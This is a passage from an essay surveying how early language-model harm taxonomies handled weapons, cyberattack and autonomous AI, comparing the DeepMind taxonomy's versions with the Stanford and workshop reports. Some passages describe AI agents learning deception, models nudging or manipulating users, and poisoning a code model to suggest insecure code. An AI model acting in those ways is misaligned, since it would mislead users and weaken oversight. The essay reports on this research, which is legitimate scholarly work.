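# How the language-model harm taxonomies of 2021 and 2022 treated weapons, cyberattack and autonomous AI

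## Language models and harm taxonomies in 2021 and 2022

A harm taxonomy classifies the kinds of harm a technology may cause, with a definition and usually an example of each. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at universities and AI companies published the first broad taxonomies for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They wrote at length about discrimination, exclusion, misinformation, privacy and environmental cost. Some of these texts included a few lines on weapons, cyberattack and AI systems that act on their own, others referred readers to other literature on these subjects, and the rest omitted them. Whether that was sound judgement or a failure of foresight depends partly on what the models of the time could do.

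### What a language model was in 2021

A language model is a system that has learned to predict text, and can therefore also generate it. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a report from the AI laboratory DeepMind, set out the standard form. The model assigns a probability to a whole sequence of words by multiplying the probabilities of its parts:

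p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of the next word given all the words before it. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model assigns a high probability to text like its training data. A program writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, and it affects the outside world only if a person or another program acts on the text.

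GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI presented in 2020, was the reference point for the early lists. A user could show it a few clumsy English sentences with their corrections, and it would correct the next one. It could write several paragraphs of news that readers struggled to tell from human work. OpenAI's researchers also reported that long passages repeated themselves or lost coherence, and that the model had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. By 2021 a coding assistant based on GPT-3 was producing short programs. Weidinger and colleagues noted that people still had to select and correct such code before it ran smoothly, but expected this to become less necessary.

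In the DeepMind report, a "language agent" is a system whose only output is text. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves "AI agent" for systems that use tools, take actions on the web and hand tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. As early as 2020, OpenAI's researchers had suggested that useful language systems might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions than as making predictions.

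A rough measure of the distance between the two definitions is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, at which a model fails half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated it at 2 seconds for GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, and about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model of 2025. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* gives 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, the 2022 model behind the first ChatGPT. Early in 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours because the test was running short of hard tasks. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had written, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities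 are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". These estimates are for software tasks, so they do not measure the ability to do harm in general, but they do show how little a model of 2021 could complete without a person at each step.

### Harm, hazard and risk

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines harms as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation". Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

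An invented exchange in the DeepMind report illustrates the difference between hazard, harm and risk. A user describes a sudden headache, faintness and double vision, and the model answers that it is probably a hangover. The answer is the hazard, the untreated aneurysm is the harm, and the risk depends on how often such answers occur, how many people act on them and how badly those people fare. The risk does not necessarily fall as the model improves. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more. The distinction matters for weapons and cyberattack because in 2021 there was little such harm from language models to record, but the possible severity was high. A list of harms already suffered could therefore omit dangers that a list of risks might include.

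Most of the early lists took a sociotechnical approach, which treats harm as arising from both a technical system and the society that uses it. Two basic categories recur. Representational harm comes from demeaning, stereotyping or erasing a social group. Shelby and colleagues give the example of an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returns a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women. Allocative harm comes from distributing resources or opportunities unfairly, as when hiring software ranks men's CVs above women's. Both cases depend on social conditions as well as code. Weidinger and colleagues describe a recruitment tool that learned to favour men from the company's record of past hiring.

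### Who uses a taxonomy

Weidinger and colleagues wanted to help organisations that build language models make responsible decisions, to inform public debate, and to guide research on remedies. Shelby and colleagues wrote with practitioners who know little about harms in mind. They suggest that a policy specialist may need only the broad headings, while an engineer writing a test needs the finer ones.

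*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), a tool for examining a model in the setting where people will use it, takes its types of harm from Shelby and colleagues. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of AI risks, used the DeepMind taxonomy as its starting framework. Policy groups asked for more taxonomies of harms, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) urged the US standards body NIST to give priority to comprehensive ones. Developers now have many to choose from. *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), catalogues some of them, and *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) surveys lists that range from a "top ten" to thousands of entries.

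Where a taxonomy places a risk matters because a list also steers attention. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that taxonomies draw action towards some issues and away from others, and warn that their own could hinder practitioners' imagination. A team that works through a taxonomy heading by heading will probably test for the risks that have headings, and may never reach one that appears only in a paragraph on the study's limits.

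### The GPT-3 paper as a forerunner

The paper that introduced GPT-3 already contained a short list of harms. Its section on broader impacts focused on misuse and bias, with a brief third part on energy use.

The misuse analysis followed the method of a security assessment, covering possible applications, attackers and their incentives. The applications all involved text: misinformation, spam, phishing (deceptive messages that extract passwords and similar information), abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and the cover stories that con artists use to win trust. Many of these are limited by the number of people who can write well enough, and a good model could remove that limit.

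The researchers then looked for evidence of actual misuse. They monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and computer fraud, and found much discussion after the release of GPT-2 in 2019 but few experiments since, and no successful deployments. Well-resourced groups, including state-backed ones, do not discuss their operations openly, so the researchers consulted professional threat analysts, who saw no discernible change. Unreliable output was part of the explanation, since a disinformation bot that produces nonsense once in a hundred posts still needs a person to check it. The researchers concluded that the threat from low- and mid-skilled attackers was not immediate, but that better models would eventually interest attackers more.

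The GPT-3 paper measured bias in the model's output. Of 388 occupations tested, 83% were more likely to be followed by a word for a man than a word for a woman. Words such as "violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. The paper also reported that training took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), while generating a hundred pages of text used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of energy.

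All three subjects also appeared in the DeepMind taxonomy, along with others such as privacy. The evidence was again uneven. The discussion of bias included test results from the model itself, while the discussion of misuse relied on an argument about the future and a report that little had happened yet. Computer crime was covered only where text could aid it, and weapons were not among the applications discussed.

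### The documents

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind built their taxonomy on several papers from earlier in 2021. Tamkin and colleagues reported on a workshop about large language models. Bender and colleagues criticized ever larger models in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Kenton and colleagues studied how language agents might go wrong, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote a long report on "foundation models", their name for large models that serve many uses. A conference version of the DeepMind taxonomy followed in 2022. Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on harms from all kinds of algorithmic systems, not just language models.

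| First published | Document | Authors | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Workshop report on large language models | Tamkin and colleagues | Stanford University, OpenAI |
| March 2021 | "Stochastic Parrots" paper | Bender and colleagues | University of Washington, Black in AI |
| March 2021 | Study of language agents | Kenton and colleagues | DeepMind |
| August 2021 | Report on foundation models | Bommasani and colleagues | Stanford University |
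| December 2021 | DeepMind taxonomy, full report | Weidinger and colleagues | DeepMind, with Caltech, University of Toronto and University College Dublin |
| June 2022 | DeepMind taxonomy, conference version | Weidinger and colleagues | DeepMind and university partners |
| October 2022 | Taxonomy of sociotechnical harms | Shelby and colleagues | Google, McGill University, Australian National University |

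All of them predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

### What "weapons", "cyber" and "autonomy" can mean

"Weapons" has three meanings in this literature. A model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for instance by explaining a step that a novice could not work out. It might help write the software for an autonomous weapon, which is the possibility Weidinger and colleagues mention. Or armed forces might use the model itself to sort intelligence or propose targets. The remedies have little in common. For example, a filter that refuses questions about nerve agents would not stop a defence ministry from contracting with the model's developer.

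Bengio and colleagues define a cyberattack as a malicious attempt to gain access to a computer system, network or device. A language model can help a human attacker by drafting phishing messages, writing malware or pointing out flaws in the target's software. A model with tools can also carry out the attack itself, from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data. For the text-only systems of 2021, the realistic worry was that they would help human attackers.

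"Autonomy" causes the most confusion, because it can refer to a machine's autonomy or a person's. The Ai2 catalogue contains both uses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy on catastrophic risks, lists "Model autonomy" alongside cybersecurity and CBRN threats. A 2023 taxonomy has a heading for "Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms", which concerns people's ability to run their own lives. Bengio and colleagues use separate terms. They define human autonomy as the capacity to form and act on one's own beliefs, values and goals, and use "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

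The early lists tend to use "autonomy" to mean human autonomy. Weidinger and colleagues warn that a model that deceives its user threatens personal autonomy, and Shelby and colleagues count loss of agency among interpersonal harms, with automated profiling as one cause. A reader searching these texts for "autonomy" could easily mistake a concern about manipulation for one about runaway machines. Autonomy risk, in the sense grouped with weapons and cyberattack, is the risk that an AI system takes harmful actions nobody directed. An autonomous weapon that hits the target its operators chose is therefore a weapons risk rather than an autonomy risk, even if they don't steer it on the way.

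### Three placements

Writers list a risk marginally when they give it an entry or a phrase but little discussion. They defer it when they name it and refer the reader to other literature, as Weidinger and colleagues do with superintelligence. They leave it out when they give it neither an entry nor a pointer to other literature.

A single taxonomy may treat different risks differently, and it may cover one meaning of a word but not another. For example, it may mention code for autonomous weapons but not mention biological weapons. Leaving a risk out does not prove that the writers thought it negligible, since it may fall outside the question they set out to answer. Deferring a risk to other literature is harder to assess, because its value to a reader depends on whether that literature covered the risk in usable detail and whether the people who relied on the taxonomy read it.

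## The DeepMind taxonomy: cyberattack and weapons as one anticipated risk among 21

The DeepMind taxonomy covers malware and code for autonomous weapons in one short entry among its 21 risks. Weidinger and colleagues refer the reader to other literature for superintelligence and other distant dangers. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons do not appear in the taxonomy.

The taxonomy exists in two versions. The December 2021 report has about 40 pages before its bibliography. Six months later, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) shortened it to nine denser pages for a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, under the title *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, and changed some of their judgements.

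### How the researchers made the list

DeepMind's researchers began with horizon scanning, a structured attempt to spot emerging issues early. In multidisciplinary workshops and discussions, they collected risks that people had already encountered in work with language models and tried to foresee others. They then reviewed the literature to understand these risks better and check for gaps. Weidinger and colleagues list their sources as sociotechnical research, gender studies, philosophy and political science; technical work on safety, robustness and benchmarks; and policy papers, civil society reports and news articles. In the 2021 report, the researchers give a similar list and say they added some risks from their own experience.

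Both lists of fields include AI safety, but neither includes computer security, biosecurity or arms control. The workshops also drew on the staff of a single company, and the authors acknowledge that the taxonomy needs more kinds of expertise. A specialist in malware or pathogens might have asked for more than one short entry, but this is a guess, because neither version records who attended the workshops or which suggestions the group dropped.

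### Six areas and two labels

The taxonomy sorts risks into six areas by how the harm comes about. A model may reproduce the unjust or abusive language in its training data (discrimination, exclusion and toxicity). It may reveal true but harmful information (information hazards), or give false information that people believe (misinformation harms). Someone may deliberately use the model to hurt others (malicious uses). People may trust a conversational system too much because it seems human (human-computer interaction harms). The sixth area covers the environmental and economic effects of wide use.

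The 2021 report also labels each of its 21 risks "observed", meaning that the risk has already appeared, or "anticipated", meaning that further work is needed to show it in the real world. A standard note accompanies each label. For observed risks, the note calls for a mitigation strategy and for tools to test models against a standard of acceptability. For anticipated risks, it calls for further analysis of how likely the problem is and when it would be a significant concern.

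| Area in the 2021 report | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; lower performance for some languages and groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from bad information; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | None |
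| Malicious uses | None | Disinformation; fraud, scams and manipulation; code for cyberattacks, weapons or malicious use; surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Stereotypes in the design of assistants | Overreliance on human-like systems; exploiting users' trust |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental harm; unequal access to benefits | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies |

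The taxonomy lists 11 observed risks and 10 anticipated ones. All seven risks of discrimination and misinformation are observed, and all four malicious uses are anticipated.

The split partly reflects how researchers find evidence. Anyone with access to a model can sample its output and count the stereotypes or false claims, but malicious use requires a person with bad intentions, who has good reason to hide it. OpenAI's researchers had run into this problem when they looked for misuse of language models in 2020.

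Neither version ranks the risks by severity. The labels reflect how much evidence there is for a risk, so the same test applies to an attack on a country's infrastructure and a wrong answer about traffic rules.

### The entry on code for cyberattacks and weapons

The entry's full heading is "Assisting code generation for cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use". It is about 200 words long, the shortest of the four entries on malicious uses. It opens with an invented exchange in which a user asks for a trojan (a malicious program disguised as a harmless one) to break into the Panama Canal authority's computer systems. The model supplies code that works or nearly works. The entry does not discuss the consequences of such an attack, which could disrupt shipping around the world.

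Weidinger and colleagues then argue that if coding tools come to need less and less human correction, people could use them to write malware, or to help create code for harmful technologies "such as autonomous weapon systems". They say nothing more about weapons in the entry, giving no example or source for this part of the risk and no explanation of what simple code would contribute to a weapon.

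On malware, the DeepMind report cites the developers of GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant based on GPT-3. In their Codex paper of July 2021, they suggested that such tools might make polymorphic malware, which changes its own features to escape detection, cheaper to produce. They knew the tool well, but they were forecasting a risk, not reporting an attack. Their forecast was very recent, since the DeepMind team finished its report that summer.

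Nearly half of the entry concerns text rather than code. Ranade and colleagues had used GPT-2 to generate false information about cyber threats that expert security analysts believed. The researchers argued that such fakes could draw analysts away from real flaws towards imaginary ones. This is the entry's only experiment, and it shows that generated text can deceive defenders, not that a model can break into systems.

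An appendix to the 2021 report lists the evidence for each risk. It lists eleven sources for stereotypes and unfair discrimination, and one source for cyberattacks and weapons, the Codex paper.

In this entry, the attacker is always a person with a coding tool. The taxonomy does not cover a model that searches a network for weaknesses and exploits them by itself. That omission fits the systems it described, which only produced text.

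### Religious bias and malware under the rule

Two examples show what the labels do in practice.

Abid and colleagues tested GPT-3 for religious bias and found that it linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases and "Jewish" with "money" in 5%. Because these results come from a large language model, the risk counts as observed and the standard note calls for mitigation. The 2021 report covers religious bias in its entry on stereotypes, which is roughly 1,500 words long. There, Weidinger and colleagues explain that bias should be expected by default because training text records past injustice, represents some communities better than others, and may contain small biases that a model amplifies. They also discuss six practical complications, one of which is that some stereotypes show only across many samples. For instance, a model may write stories in which the villain is never a woman,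 although no single story is objectionable.

By the same test, malware is an anticipated risk rather than an observed one. The evidence is the forecast by Copilot's developers, and the report cites no case of a language model producing malware that anyone used. The note calls for more analysis, and the entry has about 200 words.

In the 2021 report, whether a risk was labelled observed or anticipated did not strictly determine the length of its entry. The entry on disinformation, an anticipated risk, has about 500 words, while the entry on leading users to unethical acts, an observed risk, is shorter than the one on malware. In the conference version, Weidinger and colleagues say that they discuss observed risks in detail, covering the nature of the harm, examples and mitigations, and outline anticipated risks "at a coarser level of detail". In that version, the entry on stereotypes has about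 440 words and the cyber entry about 75.

For stereotypes, the conference version adds results from Gopher, a DeepMind language model, and suggests several remedies, including documenting and curating the training data and working with the groups affected. But the cyberattack entry has no section on evidence or mitigation. A developer worried about malware would have only the general advice on malicious use, which is to limit access to the model and monitor how people use it.

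There is a good argument for this division of space, since researchers had measured bias and tried remedies, which left more to report. Several pages of speculation about malware would not have helped anyone. But the amount of evidence also depends on which risks researchers have studied. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not usually analyse language models for many of the listed risks, and that benchmarks exist for only some of them. A risk that nobody has tested for will tend to stay classed as anticipated, and allotting space by evidence then gives it less attention in the next list.

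### What counted as observed

A risk could be labelled "observed" without evidence that anyone had been harmed. For harm from bad medical or legal advice, the main evidence was a trial in which medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and it said yes. For leading users to unethical or illegal acts, the main evidence was a test in which GPT-3 did only slightly better than chance at matching virtues such as honesty to descriptions of behaviour. Neither test involved a user acting on the model's output. For stereotypes in the design of assistants, the evidence came largely from commercial voice assistants, and Weidinger and colleagues note that most dialogue tools of the time did not rely on large language models.

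The evidence for disinformation was at least as strong, but the 2021 report labels the risk anticipated. A student had used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached first place on Hacker News, a technology forum, and few readers noticed that a machine had written it. Researchers had prompted GPT-3 to imitate the writing of violent far-right groups. Simpler bots had flooded a US government consultation on internet regulation in 2017, creating a false impression of public opinion. The report describes the risk of such false majorities as one that "has already manifested", despite labelling the entry anticipated.

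A stricter reading of the rule might explain this, since a student's stunt is not a disinformation campaign, but under that reading a trial with a fictitious patient is not medical harm either. The boundary was a matter of judgement, and the rule seems to have been applied more strictly to misuse than to errors and bias.

This suggests that fairly modest evidence could have changed the label for cyberattack. If a chatbot's answer in a mock consultation was enough for medical harm, a published trial in which a model wrote working malware would probably have been enough too, but the report cites no such trial.

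### Security secrets, and the missing weapons

Cyberattack appears a second time among the information hazards. Weidinger and colleagues take the term "information hazard" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for risks from spreading true information. Their examples include telling someone how to avoid taxes or cover up a crime.

One of the three information hazards is the risk that a model leaks or correctly infers sensitive information. In an invented exchange, a user asks for NASA's biggest current security weakness, and the model gives a true, classified answer that it has worked out from many documents. According to the taxonomy, future models may be able to combine scattered data in this way to infer a business secret or a military strategy.

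The taxonomy also describes a more immediate route to harm, in which a model could point a malicious user to security flaws that would otherwise be hard to find. GPT-2's training data included online discussions of code, some of them from GitHub, and such discussions may describe flaws that nobody has fixed. This risk is closer to an attacker's work than the entry on malicious code, which covers writing programs rather than finding weaknesses. The taxonomy again labels the risk as anticipated.

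A search of both full texts finds no mention of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A reader might expect them in the entry on secrets, because a model that assembles a military strategy from scattered documents could assemble instructions for a chemical or biological weapon in the same way. The "viruses" in the abstract of the 2021 report are computer viruses, and "toxic" describes language. Apart from the entry on code and its summaries, weapons come up only in an example of bad legal advice, where a model misinforms someone about which weapons they may own.

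The DeepMind taxonomy presents information hazards as having no easy remedy. Openness can protect people as well as endanger them, and a model that withholds information may create a new form of censorship or make useful knowledge harder to reach. Researchers can weigh each dataset or paper before they publish it, but such case-by-case control may be impossible for the information a model reveals. These points would all apply to knowledge about weapons, so the taxonomy had a suitable category for the subject and some of the reasoning needed to address it.

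### Deception, manipulation and control

No entry is devoted to AI systems that take harmful actions nobody directed. The nearest material is in several passages on deception and manipulation.

In the entry on false information, Weidinger and colleagues describe a model that causes a false belief as deceiving the user. The deception needs no intention, because the model is only producing likely text. They say such deception may later lead to AI safety risks, for example where people overestimate what a model can do, and refer to other work on those risks.

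The entry on fraud describes manipulation carried out by a person. Someone could train a model on another person's messages until it imitates them well, try out many versions of a message on the imitation, and send the real person the one that worked best. The entry mentions election campaigns as one possible use. It compares the technique to a known method of attacking AI systems, in which attackers who cannot see inside their target build a similar system and practise on that.

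The case closest to autonomy risk comes from a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which two AI agents negotiated in ordinary language and learned through trial and reward. They began to use deception, "without any explicit human design", because it helped them reach their goals. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that a conversational system trained in a more targeted way might learn to nudge or deceive its users.

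The 2021 version used this experiment to illustrate an entry on exploiting users' trust, and that entry is mainly about getting people to reveal private information. In the conference version, Weidinger and colleagues give nudging, deception and manipulation their own heading among the anticipated risks. So the part of the taxonomy closest to autonomy risk became more prominent, while the part on cyberattack shrank.

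The 2021 report also mentions a loss of control, but one caused by users' trust rather than by a machine escaping human authority. People who come to trust a conversational system blindly may follow its advice without reflection, and so effectively give up control over their decisions. The remedy is to make users less inclined to do this.

### What the scope clauses excluded

Much of what a modern reader may find missing from the 2021 report was outside the scope that Weidinger and colleagues set at its start. They excluded risks that depend on capabilities several years away, such as those "several step changes beyond the state-of-the-art". For some of these, they pointed to the literature on existential risk and AI safety, citing a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on how to control an AI that only answers questions, and a 2021 study of language agents by Kenton and colleagues.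 Four of that study's six authors also worked on the taxonomy. In a separate sentence, Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks from superintelligence, in the sense of Bostrom's 2014 book.

The taxonomy also excluded harms from training a model, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data. It left out risks that depend on specific applications, and models that combine language with vision or robotics.

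These clauses plainly excluded AI systems that escape human control. Malware was in scope because coding assistants already existed. Autonomous weapons were partly in scope, since the taxonomy could cover their code but excluded work on robotics, which included machines that use vision and move.

The authors give no reason for leaving out chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The scope clauses alone do not explain the omission, because a model needs no camera or robotic arm to answer questions about chemistry. The authors may have thought that useful answers were several step changes away. But they included the inference of military secrets, which they expected only of future models, so a present lack of ability was not enough to exclude a risk.

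The conference version defines its scope differently. Weidinger and colleagues focus there on risks that appear in current state-of-the-art models. They acknowledge that many of these risks "intersect with longer-term concerns", and refer readers to Bostrom's book, to Kenton and colleagues, and to a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The test is now whether a risk concerns existing models, rather than how far away a capability is, as in the 2021 clause. Anticipated risks are still included because Weidinger and colleagues consider them likely enough to merit attention, a judgement that the abstract says is based on assessments of other language technologies. That method works best for problems that older technologies have already shown, such as email scams and automated surveillance, and is much less useful for a danger with no precedent in language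 technology, such as a system that helps people make a pathogen.

The authors present the narrow scope as a practical choice, meant to break a large subject into pieces that a research team could work on. They did not attempt a full ethical evaluation, which would also have to weigh the benefits of language models. On misuse, they cite the workshop report by Tamkin and colleagues, which concluded that it is difficult to work out all the ways people might use or misuse these models.

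They worked on the taxonomy from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and called it "a snapshot in time". They thought they had probably missed risks that would become visible only later, and described the taxonomy as "merely a starting point" that would need updates.

### What changed in the conference version

The June 2022 version was the first opportunity for such an update. It keeps the six areas, renames two of them, and merges or splits several entries. The abstract still gives the total as 21 risks, although the text has headings for only 20.

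| Area | Observed, 2021 | Anticipated, 2021 | Observed, 2022 | Anticipated, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Malicious uses | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Human-computer interaction | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Environment and economy | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Two risks changed labels. Unequal access to the benefits of language models went from observed to anticipated, and disinformation went from anticipated to observed. Weidinger and colleagues do not explain either change. The evidence they discuss for disinformation is not new. It includes the student's blog post and a study in which readers could not tell machine-written fake news from the human kind, both of which the 2021 report had cited. But the definition of an observed risk did change. It is now one "already evidenced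 in LMs", with no mention of the real world, and a convincing demonstration meets that standard more easily than the earlier one.

Disinformation escaped the heaviest cuts because of its new label. Its entry went from about 500 words to just under 300 and has its own discussion of evidence and mitigation. The entry on fraud, still classed as an anticipated risk, went from about 600 words to about 80. The surveillance and cyberattack entries were each cut to about 75 words. The cyberattack entry lost a smaller share of its length than the fraud entry only because it was so short to begin with.

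The entry lost all of its material on weapons. Its new heading is "Assisting code generation for cyber security threats", and the sentence about autonomous weapon systems is gone, along with the Panama Canal example and the expectation that coding tools would need less and less human help. The two remaining sentences repeat the forecast by Copilot's developers about polymorphic malware and the point that false reports could distract security specialists. Elsewhere, weapons are still mentioned in the example of bad legal advice, and the word "weaponisation" appears beside malicious code in a summary table at the end.

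Elsewhere, the conference version adds newer evidence, some of it related to security. It lists leaks of sensitive information as an observed risk, citing a finding that Copilot revealed working API keys, the codes that programs use to access online services. The same paragraph now says that a model might infer a military strategy, though this remains a prediction. The cyber entry has no newer evidence; both of its sources date from 2021, and the longer report had already used them.

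## Reports that divided these risks among chapters and companion papers

Weidinger and colleagues could leave some dangers to other literature because three documents from earlier in 2021 had covered many related subjects: the record of a workshop on GPT-3, a long report from Stanford University, and a DeepMind paper on how language agents might misbehave. These documents discuss disinformation, attacks on AI systems, deception and catastrophe. But the help a model might give someone who wants to break into a computer or build a weapon falls between these subjects and gets little more than an occasional sentence.

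### The GPT-3 workshop

In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. Their fields included computer science, linguistics, philosophy and cyber policy. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised the discussion without naming the speakers.

Weidinger and colleagues cited this summary to support the claim that nobody can list every misuse of a language model. GPT-3 could summarise, chat, search, write essays and generate code, a range that one participant called a large "capability surface". Because the model accepts any text as input, its developers cannot work out in advance everything it might do. OpenAI partly addressed this by keeping the model behind an online interface, where the company could restrict its use. Participants also discussed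 red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to misuse a model, and asked how a large community could get enough access to do it. They thought developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results.

Participants discussed only misuses that involved text, mainly disinformation. One participant doubted that the danger was great, because photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears and had already made people wary, and because human propagandists might still be cheaper than a model. Others thought a model would cost much less than training and paying writers. They agreed that someone should study the costs.

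Tamkin and colleagues ended their summary with a list of research questions. One is whether to worry more about spam from people seeking profit or about propaganda from states. Another is how much money and skill a malicious person would need to misuse a language model, compared with other ways of reaching the same goal. This is close to what researchers now call uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other tools. The question would apply equally to malware or nerve agents, but the summary mentions neither. It lists code generation as one of GPT-3's abilities but not as a way to misuse it.

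The summary has one paragraph on alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what people want, but lists nine possible remedies for bias. A participant pointed out that some models treat every word as equally important, while a person minds a wrong age much more than a misplaced preposition. Participants thought alignment would matter most for "embodied" agents, which learn by acting in their surroundings. They did not discuss a model escaping human control, although one said GPT-3 was the first system for which it was "not a dumb thing to ask whether it's AGI" (a machine able to learn anything a human can).

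This is weak evidence about what the participants thought of weapons or cyberattack, because a summary of one meeting records what came up, not what everyone considered important. But it does show that the reference adds little to the DeepMind taxonomy, since a reader who followed it looking for more misuses would find fewer than the taxonomy contains.

### How the Stanford report divided the subject

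In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) tried to cover nearly everything in one volume. More than 100 people contributed to its 26 sections, and a small team wrote each section. The page counts below come from the 2022 revised edition.

| Section | Pages | Main examples | Weapons, cyberattack and autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity and fairness | 6 | Stereotypes; speech recognition that works badly for speakers of African American English | None |
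| Environment | 6 | Carbon emissions from training and using models | None |
| Misuse | 4 | Disinformation; faked videos used for harassment | None |
| Security and privacy | 4 | Tampering with training data; stealing models; leaks of private data | Attacks on models, not attacks that models assist |
| AI safety and alignment | 4 | Systems that pursue the wrong goal | Autonomous AI; weapons that fire by accident |

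Inequity and environment together fill twelve pages, as do misuse, security and safety. The gaps come from how each team defined its subject.

In the misuse section, Bosselut, Grossman and Newman define misuse as using a model for what it was built to do, such as generating language, with the intention of causing harm. Asking a coding model for malware would fit this definition, but they develop only two examples, manipulative content and harassment. For manipulative content, they cite a Russian influence operation aimed at Americans that had a budget of $12.2 million in 2017, and people in Russia who later paid American freelancers $75 to $200 an article for disinformation. With a language model, a few editors correcting machine-written drafts could replace many of those writers. For harassment, they describe the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who left public life for months after someone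 put her face onto a pornographic video. The second half of the section covers using models to detect such content.

Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li, who wrote the security section, compare a foundation model to an operating system because many applications depend on it, so a single flaw can spread to all of them. They also cite an experiment that comes close to cyberattack, in which Schuster and colleagues found that a few malicious files in the training data could make a code-completion tool based on GPT-2 suggest insecure code to programmers. The attacker in that experiment corrupts a model but does not need a model's help to do so.

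The security section also has a paragraph on "dual use", the use of a model for purposes its makers did not foresee. Its example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text and that others could adapt for facial recognition. The paragraph refers the reader to the misuse section for more on dual use, and the misuse section refers the reader back to the security section for attackers who exploit a model's unintended abilities. Someone looking for a discussion of models that write malware could therefore be sent from one section to the other and back.

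Tamkin, Keeling, Ryan and von Arx mention weapons in their section on AI safety. They consider global catastrophes, which they call more speculative than the risks in the misuse and security sections but far greater in magnitude. They explain how a model trained only to predict text could come to behave as if it had goals. Its training data includes people using language to get what they want, for instance by persuading others, and a model that predicts such text well may acquire the same skill. A robot trained to imitate people in videos might try to punch its operator if some videos showed boxing. Future systems that train together in a simulated world might learn deception and strategic planning.

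Tamkin and his co-writers then describe two ways a future model could contribute to a catastrophe. Institutions might use models they do not understand to maximise a simple measure such as profit or GDP, doing great harm to everything the measure leaves out. Or a model might fail in unfamiliar conditions. In a military system, such a failure could fire weapons and perhaps start a war. Foundation models make this worse because the same model may run several critical systems, including the backup, so all of them could fail together.

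These are weapons that an army already has and that go off by mistake. The section does not discuss a model that helps someone make a weapon. The closest material is in the section on healthcare and biomedicine, which describes how models could help design molecules. It lists several successes of language models trained on proteins, including predicting the mutations that let a virus escape the immunity a vaccine provides. Such predictions are valuable to vaccine designers, but they might also interest someone who wanted a more dangerous virus. The section ends with four challenges, which do not include misuse: combining different kinds of data, explaining a model's decisions, meeting legal and ethical requirements, and coping with new settings.

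Creel and colleagues mention cyberwarfare in the section on the ethics of scale, where they consider whether developers should release their models. They argue that withholding a model would do little to prevent large-scale disinformation, cyberwarfare or targeted phishing, because anyone capable of these could probably build a similar model. In their view, the harms that should count against release are those from people who could use a model but not build one. They list spam, abuse, fake reviews and cheating on tests, and judge that the benefits of release outweigh these harms.

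This argument supports giving cyberattack little weight, but only if serious attackers can train their own models. That may be true of states. It is much less plausible for a criminal gang that can break into companies but cannot train a large model, a case Creel and colleagues do not consider. They also write in the same passage that few research teams have the resources to develop foundation models.

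The environment section shows how much further a team could go with a harm it could measure. Henderson, Gillespie and Jurafsky propose a formula for the overall value of a model M:

V(M) = S(M) − C(M) − E(M) − O(M)

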